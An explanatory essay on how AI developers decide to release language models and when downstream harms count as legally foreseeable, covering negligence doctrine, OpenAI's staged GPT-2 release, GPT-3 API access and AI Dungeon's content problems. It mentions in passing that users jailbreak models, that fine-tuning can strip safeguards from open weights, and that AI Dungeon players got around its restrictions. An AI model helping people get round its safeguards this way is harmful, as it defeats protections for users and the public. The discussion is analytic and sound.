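# Release decisions for large language models and foreseeable downstream harms

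## What a release decision is and when a harm is foreseeable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies build such models. A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use a model, in what form, when and under what conditions. Since 2019, some developers have published models for anyone to download, some have sold access over the internet, and some have held models back because they thought them too dangerous. Harm has followed some releases. Families have sued developers, alleging that chatbots encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. Other effects, such as those on schools and jobs, spread so widely that no one person could sue over them. Whether a developer should be held responsible for a harm depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, and people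 use that word in several senses.

Part of the difficulty comes from how developers make these models. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a model as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using a vast array of numbers, called weights or parameters. These numbers start out more or less random. A training program gives the model the first five words of "The cat sat on a mat", compares its prediction with the real last word, and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this over much of the text on the internet. Developers then refine the model with examples of good answers and rewards for success at tasks, and they may connect it to tools such as a web browser. No programmer writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and nobody can determine it simply by inspecting the numbers.

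The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses in advance, because the same weights can be used to write a sales email, explain a diagnosis or debug a program. The maker of a system that only drives cars can more easily work through what might go wrong on a road. Outsiders also add software to a model or train it further, so some uses do not exist on the day of release. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and another that makes email so easy to send that a malware peddler reaches far more computers, though neither model has a fault. A developer may still be able to list the kinds of harm, and much of the legal argument is about whether that is enough.

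### From training to withdrawal

A developer makes the release decision in stages, over months or years. It first decides to train a model, which means choosing the data and buying the computing power. It may then train a larger version on more of both. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size, as Abungu notes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), so scaling up makes prediction harder, and tests on the smaller version can miss what the larger one will do.

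A company's own staff usually use a model before outsiders see it, mostly for AI research. During this internal deployment, a model with access to real computers can already do damage, and Ramakrishnan counts this among the risks that liability rules have to cover. Limited access comes next, giving a chosen group, such as researchers or the operators of critical infrastructure, early use of the model and time to find and fix weaknesses. Public access opens the model to everyone through a website, an app, or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer may also publish the weights, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Companies skip some of these steps, and many never publish weights.

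Developers still make release decisions after launch. Updating a model that people already use is one, because the changed version reaches them at once, often without any choice on their part. Developers can also withdraw a release. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, one of its language models, within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. Meta could withdraw a demo on a website, but no company can withdraw model files that other people have already copied.

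### How much control each kind of access leaves

Solaiman, a researcher at the AI model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranged the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What control the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly, though the company may announce the model or use it inside a product | None |
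| Gradual or staged | The model in steps, with time between them to look for harm | Control over whatever it has already handed out; a leak can end the schedule early |
| Hosted | A chat window or similar page on the developer's servers | Control over what people ask and what they do with the answers |
| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with the option to train the model further | Direct sight of the products that others build on the model |
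| Downloadable | The weights | Monitoring, reliable filters, and the power to cut anyone off |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | Any remaining limit on who gets the model, and much of the barrier to rebuilding it |

Some steps between release levels give up more control than others. With a hosted model or an API, the developer can still log activity, limit how many requests a user makes, filter dangerous requests and close accounts. The developer loses all of these controls once the weights are released. Anyone with modest skill can then train the safeguards away, and Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly handing over whatever abilities malicious retraining might bring out.

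Staged release differs from the other options on the list because it describes timing and can end at any of the more open levels. A leak can also cut it short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Restricting downloads to approved people has a similar weakness, since researchers pass files to colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this.

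Keeping a model closed leaves outsiders dependent on the company's own account of its safety and concentrates power in the few firms that can afford to build one. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, such as attempts to work out what the numbers inside a model do. On Solaiman's scale, as a release becomes more open, outside scrutiny gets easier but risk gets harder to manage.

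*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, which also depends on computing resources, technical skill and how useful the system is to the person trying it. Few people own hardware that can run a very large downloadable model, but anyone can type into a chat window. The scale is therefore not a ranking of danger, since a tightly controlled chatbot with a huge audience may well be the riskier release for a harm that arises in ordinary conversation. Risk also depends on what people could already do. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools allow, became the central measure in disputes over open models.

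### Predicted, predictable and preventable

People arguing about a harmful release often conflate three questions: whether anyone predicted the harm, whether a reasonable developer should have predicted it, and whether the developer could have prevented it without an unacceptable burden. These questions can have different answers and require different evidence.

Published warnings, test results and company email show whether anyone predicted a harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that plaintiffs in American product cases can use a company's own safety reports and risk analyses to prove what it knew or could foresee. A warning from outside the company is weaker evidence. Critics have predicted many harms from AI, some of which never occurred, and a developer could not release any model if it stopped for every warning.

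A developer should have predicted a harm if a competent developer would have. Courts expect an expert to take the care of a prudent expert, so having no record of a risk is no defence if a competent developer would have looked for it. Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) say in *Ethics Whitepaper* that it is challenging to foresee the downstream effects of even a seemingly simple AI system. They also list ways to try, including question sheets about how people might abuse the system and AHA!, a method that uses crowd-workers and language models to generate descriptions of possible harms. As such methods become easier to use and more familiar, developers have less excuse for failing to think of a harm.

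Whether a developer can prevent a harm is a separate question from whether it can foresee it. A carmaker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and it may still sell them. A developer can likewise be certain that somebody will use its model to write a fraudulent email, yet have no way to stop that person without also refusing thousands of honest requests. A company's written warning about a harm proves that the company predicted it, but to show fault, a critic still has to name something the company should have done.

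### Negligence and the kind of harm

Negligence is the branch of law that deals with carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain in a 2024 Lawfare article that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and that this duty already covers developing, storing and releasing advanced models. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

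A person who sues a developer for negligence has to establish four elements: the developer owed them a duty of care, it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, the breach caused the harm, and the law compensates that kind of damage. Abungu counts five because causation has two parts. The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is close enough to make liability fair, which lawyers call proximate cause. American courts consider foreseeability when they decide duty, breach and proximate cause. Judges rule on duty and usually leave the rest to juries. A few states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, on the view that it depends on the facts and so the jury should decide it.

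The damage requirement excludes many negligence claims because the law protects people against physical injury far more readily than against lost money or emotional distress on its own. Ramakrishnan argues that if a developer's carelessness lets an AI sales agent defraud a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against anyone under current doctrine.

A developer can be negligent without having foreseen the exact harm that occurred. Abungu illustrates this with an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent, because both exposed other people to the same range of dangers, and neither had to foresee the particular crash. Courts are stricter when they consider proximate cause. The injury must be of the same general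 nature as the risk that made the conduct careless, and a claim can fail if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too unexpected. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), the best-known American case on the point, a railway guard caused a passenger's package to fall. It held fireworks, which exploded and injured a woman some distance away. The court held that the railroad owed her no duty, since nobody could have expected a dropped package to endanger her.

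Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how a lawyer describes it. Almost any developer could foresee that a chatbot might give dangerous encouragement to a suicidal user, but none could foresee the exact sentences a model would produce for a particular person late in a long conversation. Abungu expects plaintiffs to describe the harm in general terms and defendants in specific ones. In personal injury cases Abungu sides with the plaintiffs, because developers chose designs that perform well and are hard to predict, and so should not escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts part of this argument. Alignment failures, in which a model acts against the intentions of the people it is meant to serve, may be foreseeable as a class even when no single instance is. But that only helps to show that the developer owed some duty, and a court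 still has to divide the fault between developer and user.

A harm can also be described too generally. "The model might hurt someone" is true of every model, so describing harms this way would make every harm foreseeable. The description should probably be just specific enough to suggest a precaution. On that view, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable developer, with the knowledge available at the time, would have expected that kind of harm as a real possibility.

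A developer may argue that a user who "jailbreaks" a model, meaning tricks it into ignoring its safeguards, has broken the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated. Otherwise, a company could build weak safeguards and then blame the users who bypassed them.

The words "at the time" guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. Jurors hear about a release only after somebody has been hurt, when the one memo that described the danger stands out and the many memos about dangers that never occurred are forgotten. Abungu notes that courts consider what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted. Judging a release decision fairly requires the same approach, which in practice means relying on dated documents, including the ones that turned out wrong.

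Product liability is a possible second route. A design defect is a design flaw that makes a product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means not telling users of a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product, though judges have begun to face the question in the chatbot cases.

### What a precaution is worth

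The usual way to think about acceptable cost comes from a barge accident. In January 1944 a string of barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody was on board to notice the leak. The court had to decide whether her owner was careless to leave her empty. The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. In Hand's words, "liability depends upon whether B is less than L multiplied by P":

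B < P × L

The owner should take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Hand found it fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour where crews were constantly moving barges. He left open whether the owner needed one at night.

Some invented numbers show how the formula would apply to a release. Suppose a developer believes that its new model has a 10% chance of causing harm worth $200 million. A delay for more testing would cost $10 million and cut that chance to 2%. Precautions rarely remove a risk altogether, so the figure to use for P is the fall in probability:

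(0.10 − 0.02) × $200 million = $16 million

The delay costs $10 million and saves $16 million in expectation, so the developer owes it to the people at risk.

Changing the inputs can change the answer. If the developer had put the chance of harm at 4%, falling to 1% with the delay, the expected saving would be $6 million and the formula would not require the delay. B is also open to dispute. If the delay also deprives users of $8 million worth of help, counting that loss raises the cost to $18 million, and again the developer may go ahead. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because it can take account of benefits to the wider public. Some scholars reject the formula as a definition of negligence, and the legal publisher Justia's commentary on Hand's opinion calls it "somewhat misleading" because there are many ways to evaluate each variable.

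For a new model, the difficulty is mostly in estimating P and L. Hand could look back over a century of court decisions about unattended boats, but a new model has no accident record, and the previous model's record may mislead because the new one can do different things. Testing before release helps, but users often find better ways to draw out a model's abilities afterwards, by training it a little further or connecting it to other software. People who want to misuse a model also adapt to its defences. Even a tiny failure rate can mean many failures. If users hold 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong (again, invented figures), there are 100 bad conversations every day.

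The size of the loss, L, is no easier to estimate. The same model may give one person a wrong date and help another attack a hospital's computers. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so many losses can occur at once instead of averaging out. For effects on education or public debate, there may be no agreed way to put a price on the loss.

The formula is still useful. A $100,000 test for a known type of failure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the same $200 million harm by at least one in two thousand. A developer that skipped the test would be at fault under almost any plausible estimate of P. Uncertainty matters much more for expensive precautions, such as a long delay or a decision not to release. Developers also cannot invoke uncertainty only for harms. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against accepting that a company can forecast its model's benefits accurately but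 cannot predict the harms.

A developer's own testing is the best source of better estimates of P and L, but it also creates documents that a plaintiff can later use to prove that the developer knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from looking for new risks and from disclosing what they find, and therefore argues that regulators or independent experts should check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating properly.

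## GPT-2 in 2019: release in stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The decision drew much attention because AI researchers usually published their models for others to download. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model, and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a sentence or two into a page of fairly coherent prose, but it sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical ones.

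OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI published a much smaller version for researchers and withheld the large model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped few groups would do so at first, which would leave time for discussion.

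### Nine months, four sizes

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and it released them from smallest to largest.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models |
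| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the process, explains why the company released smaller models first. Larger models tend to write more coherently, so OpenAI could watch how people used a weaker model before deciding whether to release a stronger one.

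Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes private access to the larger models. Partners had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. The agreement sharply limited OpenAI's liability and left its partners' unlimited.

### The evidence OpenAI gathered

OpenAI sorted possible abusers into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier had little skill and few resources, and some might just be curious. Those in the middle tier could program well enough to build a product such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

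Staff then monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements, on the theory that public discussion is an early sign of private work. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. A few had announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code to carry them out.

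Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, studied whether readers believed what GPT-2 wrote. In an early experiment a person picked out the better articles. As OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Hand-picking flatters a model, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study without it. They took 300 stories from each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program stripped out stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

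- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, although 19 readers gave the largest a perfect score, compared with 14 for the other. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away. One objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but nobody suggested that a story had no human author.

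OpenAI cited the small final increase in credibility, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the largest model. This is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk. But OpenAI was comparing the model with one it had released three months earlier, and a developer that always compares a model with its own last release could reach almost any level of risk in small enough steps. In August, OpenAI had said that the credibility research made it more cautious, but it released the 774-million-parameter model anyway. The surveys measured only whether one article seemed credible, not whether anyone changed their mind or acted on it.

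Three terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a narrow set of texts, to make white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist versions. The texts included manifestos by mass shooters and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. The researchers then gave each version the opening words "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and collected about 50 passages from each. The passages quickly took on the vocabulary of their sources, and sorting software could separate them into clear clusters by ideology. Some strayed from their ideology, including a white supremacist passage that called for the destruction of Christianity. The experiment showed that a small team could produce propaganda in bulk, but it did not test whether that propaganda would recruit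 anyone.

A reliable way to detect machine-written text would have eased these worries. OpenAI tested a simple detector on samples of which half came from GPT-2, so guessing would score 50%. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector, which OpenAI released in November, reached about 95% on the largest model, but only for long passages. Its accuracy passed 90% only at around 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts. Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76%.

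OpenAI thought that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of those, but it would also flag 49,500 posts by real people, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. The Middlebury team found a use for even a weak detector. Grover, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, missed most of the propaganda from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. If it flagged even 1% or 2% of the posts from one network of accounts, an investigator would have good reason to look closer.

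OpenAI also tested for a harm that can occur without a malicious user. Its staff read at least 100 continuations of each of several phrases and found, among other biases, that GPT-2 tended to describe criminals as male. Apart from a preference for English, the two largest models were about equally biased, so holding back the largest did little to prevent this harm.

The main gap in the evidence was misuse by states. Solaiman and colleagues considered well-resourced groups the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and these groups do not discuss their plans on public forums. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with the model, but said it could not devote significant resources to fighting such groups and left that work to specialist companies and governments. Its November finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far" therefore mostly covered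 amateurs and people of moderate skill, and for most of the nine months it covered only the smaller models.

### Objections at the time

Many specialists in language processing thought the announcement was hype. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, reported the next day that they saw GPT-2 as a larger version of an existing design and thought OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it seem special. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) replied that the public cares about what a technology can do, regardless of how new its design is, and that showing something to be possible is often the most important step. The charge is hard to settle. OpenAI published its doubts along with its decision and released the full model within nine months, which counts against the charge. But it later attributed the forum discussion of misuse to the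 media attention that followed its own announcement.

A second objection was that secrecy would damage science. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that researchers expected one another to publish their software and models so that others could check results and build on them. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and end this practice. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Zhang argued that only restricted access protects people from a destructive technology such as the atomic bomb, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas thirty years of Photoshop had made viewers sceptical. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be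 directly useful to criminals, citing a sample in which unicorns had four horns. If OpenAI did want a delay, Zhang wrote, it should commit to a release date.

In response, Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that people can distrust photographs without great harm because they mostly inform one another in words. Learning to distrust everything they read, as a defence against fake text, would itself do serious harm. He added that fake text doesn't have to be long or consistent to be harmful. Somebody had flooded an American regulator with comments opposing net neutrality, which were recognizable as fake because their format was nearly identical. A language model could write each one differently.

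Both sides expected others to reproduce the model soon. Howard estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, but a small group trying to study or counter the technology often could not. Withholding the model might therefore hinder defenders without stopping the most dangerous attackers, while releasing it at once would give nobody time to prepare. Asked which choice was right, Howard wrote that he didn't know.

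### Copies

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in about a week on Google's cloud computers. Leahy planned to publish it but decided not to after talking to other researchers. The copy was much worse than the original, despite using at least as much hardware. Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* reports that GPT-2 scored 8.63 and the copy 109.47 (lower is better) on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the next word from a long passage. Leahy attributed the gap to differences in the training set-up and thought they would be easy to fix.

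Later in the summer Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University who had never built a language model before, succeeded in replicating GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They saved some work by adapting the code that another laboratory had published for its model Grover. They released their weights in August, before OpenAI released its own, and argued that since many others could do the same, defenders might as well have the model too. In 2023 people were still downloading the dataset they had built for the project close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

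OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and it concluded that "security through obscurity", or relying on secrecy for protection, was no longer a valid release strategy. It had described the method and published smaller versions, so motivated people could rebuild the large model even if OpenAI withheld it. By November other organisations had released larger models, and OpenAI said that it was finishing its schedule to give the field a complete example of staged release. Withholding a model can delay access to its capabilities, but it achieves little once good copies are public. This does not settle whether a developer may excuse a harmful release by saying that someone else would have made it. For its next model, OpenAI sold access through an API and kept the weights private.

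### What became of the forecast

Jack Clark, who co-authored OpenAI's 2019 report and later moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. He said that well-grounded forecasts of harm do come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

The kinds of misuse that OpenAI named have all occurred. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers ten cases, among them comment spam apparently from the Philippines and covert political posting with possible links to Russia and Iran. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) match the 2019 list closely:

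- **Fraud.** A group very likely based in Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff using ChatGPT then pressed the men for larger and larger payments.
- **Impersonation.** Another group posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit, offering to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. ChatGPT produced a fake bar association card.
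- **Suspicious email.** Accounts likely based in China wrote English emails to American officials and policy analysts under the name of a consulting company. OpenAI thought that they resembled attempts to manipulate the recipients into giving something away.
- **False news.** A pro-Russian operation placed articles on African news websites under the name of a "Dr Manuel Godsin", for whose existence OpenAI found no credible evidence beyond the byline.

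The effects are harder to establish. OpenAI judged that the dating fraud was likely cheating hundreds of people a month. The criminals' messages suggested they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Much of the help was mundane, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Romance fraud is much older than language models, and nobody has shown how much less these groups would have stolen without a model.

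The measured effects of AI-assisted disinformation have mostly been small. One Russian-linked user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single request, and six of them appeared on different accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, drew over 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, drew 57. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but they suggest that getting an audience is harder than producing text. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for high electricity bills. Most of their posts got little or no response. Two months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank that used ChatGPT to promote its website. Investigators checked 36 of its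 articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, which was evidently easy enough to steal already. The campaign's social media posts drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

Like the 2019 monitoring, these reports leave out misuse that went undetected. They come from the company that sells the model and cover only the users it caught, so they cannot show what share of the world's phishing or propaganda a language model wrote. In October 2025, for example, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Other documents from this user described an effort with at least hundreds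 of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned of all this only because the user came back for help with writing reports. The posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention, but it could not see the rest of the campaign.

The 2019 forecast was therefore right about the kinds of misuse but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about GPT-2 itself. Brown's copy was free to download for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and OpenAI's monitoring found no significant misuse of language models in that time. That period is better evidence than the rest of the nine months, when a lack of misuse could have meant either that the delay was working or that there was little misuse to prevent. But it was short, and the monitoring would not have detected misuse by states.

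Solaiman and colleagues had noted that GPT-2 could not yet write convincing messages without a person checking them, and that there was no easy public tool for producing text in bulk. They called such a tool a substantial threat and said it was hard to predict when one would arrive. Later models made both possible, and the fraud cases of 2025 and 2026 fit the forecast fairly well. They also correctly predicted attempts at disinformation, but the public evidence does not show a large effect on opinion.

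The cost of copying GPT-2 also fell quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, estimated that the original training run cost about $43,000 and said in January 2026 that he could beat GPT-2 for about $73. But in February 2019, a few months' delay did little harm to OpenAI or its users, and under Hand's formula even a small chance of serious misuse could have justified it. After Brown's release in August, withholding the largest model for another two months can't have prevented much misuse.

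## GPT-3 in 2020: a larger model and a published list of warnings

In May 2020, six months after it finished releasing GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3, which had the same basic design but more than a hundred times as many parameters (175 billion). GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write short news stories without extra training for any of those tasks. OpenAI kept the weights private and, from June, offered access to the model over the internet. Its researchers also published an account of how the model might do harm, and critics and a rival laboratory published longer ones over the next 18 months.

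### Why OpenAI built a much larger model

Researchers usually had to fine-tune a language model on thousands of labelled examples to make it good at a new task, and for many tasks no such dataset existed. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that could learn a task from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt, as a person can. GPT-2 could do this only a little, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues thought the ability might improve with model size.

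They had numbers to support this. A few months earlier Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures average prediction error, and it is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that really comes next. With enough training data, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

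L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10^13

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model the size of GPT-2 and about 1.60 for one the size of GPT-3, which is 30% lower. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next word or piece of a word, so the typical probability rises from about 10% to about 20%. These figures are illustrative because the constants apply only to the kind of text Kaplan and colleagues used.

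The improvement was dependable, though 30% may seem small for a hundredfold increase. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend levelling off, and GPT-3 stayed close to it. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argue that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a company can estimate a model's performance before paying to train it. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost several million dollars. Several of this group, including Kaplan, had worked on GPT-3 before moving to Anthropic.

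The law is an observed regularity, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that the reason for it remains unclear. Along with the law, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model and relatively little on more data. Another team revised this advice in 2022.

### What the scaling law leaves out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of that text, so a model can go from failing at it to doing it well while the average barely changes. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8% and the full model 80%. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the addition problems and found only 17, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a specific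 ability with predicting the weather on a given day, which is harder than predicting it for a season.

Harmful abilities can appear in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues gave Anthropic's models descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. No one had designed the models for this task, and the researchers thought no one should use a language model for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. When the descriptions mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Larger models were both more accurate and more biased.

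Other harms increase more smoothly with model size. In the same paper, the amount of rude or disrespectful text rose steadily with size, so a developer could have projected it for a large model from measurements of small ones. Fake news also became steadily harder to spot as models grew. Brown and colleagues showed about 80 Americans per model a set of short articles, some real and some machine-written from the same 25 headlines. Readers judged correctly 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, when guessing would give 50%. OpenAI therefore knew before it sold access to GPT-3 that the model's news stories could pass as human-written.

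Forecasting has improved less than one might expect. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, fell or showed no trend. Details of the set-up, such as the number of answer choices, may change the pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that better ways of scoring remove some but not all of this irregularity. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may eventually solve the problem. Until then, developers can expect a larger model to be more capable in general, but they have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

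### Access through an API

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020 as a private beta that people had to apply to join. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would help pay for its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and the company could not predict how people would use the model, so it felt "inherently safer" to be able to change or withdraw access.

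Customers also needed approval before putting a product into use. OpenAI asked who the end users would be, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the product was. It considered a tool especially easy to abuse if it let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It would cut off uses that caused physical, emotional or psychological harm, including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

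Safety and commercial reasons both favored the API, so the choice does not show how much OpenAI would have given up for safety alone. The two can conflict later, because a company loses income whenever it refuses a customer. By September 2020 OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications, and OpenAI (2020) announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries, saying that progress on safeguards had made this possible.

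An API also could not stop others from building similar models. Ganguli and colleagues report a burst of them about a year after GPT-3, from companies in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

### AI Dungeon

The game AI Dungeon was a hard test of the controls. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, had launched it in December 2019 with an earlier OpenAI model. Players typed what their character did, and the model wrote what happened next. Simonite (2021) recounts in *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to its newer technology in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing. Latitude had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy adventures, but players found that they could get it to discuss anything with the right words. In effect, they could use the whole model without applying to OpenAI.

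Some players used it to produce sexual stories involving children. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, a new monitoring system revealed this, and OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude already knew of some cases, as its staff had previously banned players for such content, according to a Wired report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Latitude's account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, says OpenAI had it choose between building a filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would have blocked even the fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude, which thought it might otherwise lose access, built its own. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, the company began testing the filter on 26 April 2021 without telling players, and many of them turned against it.

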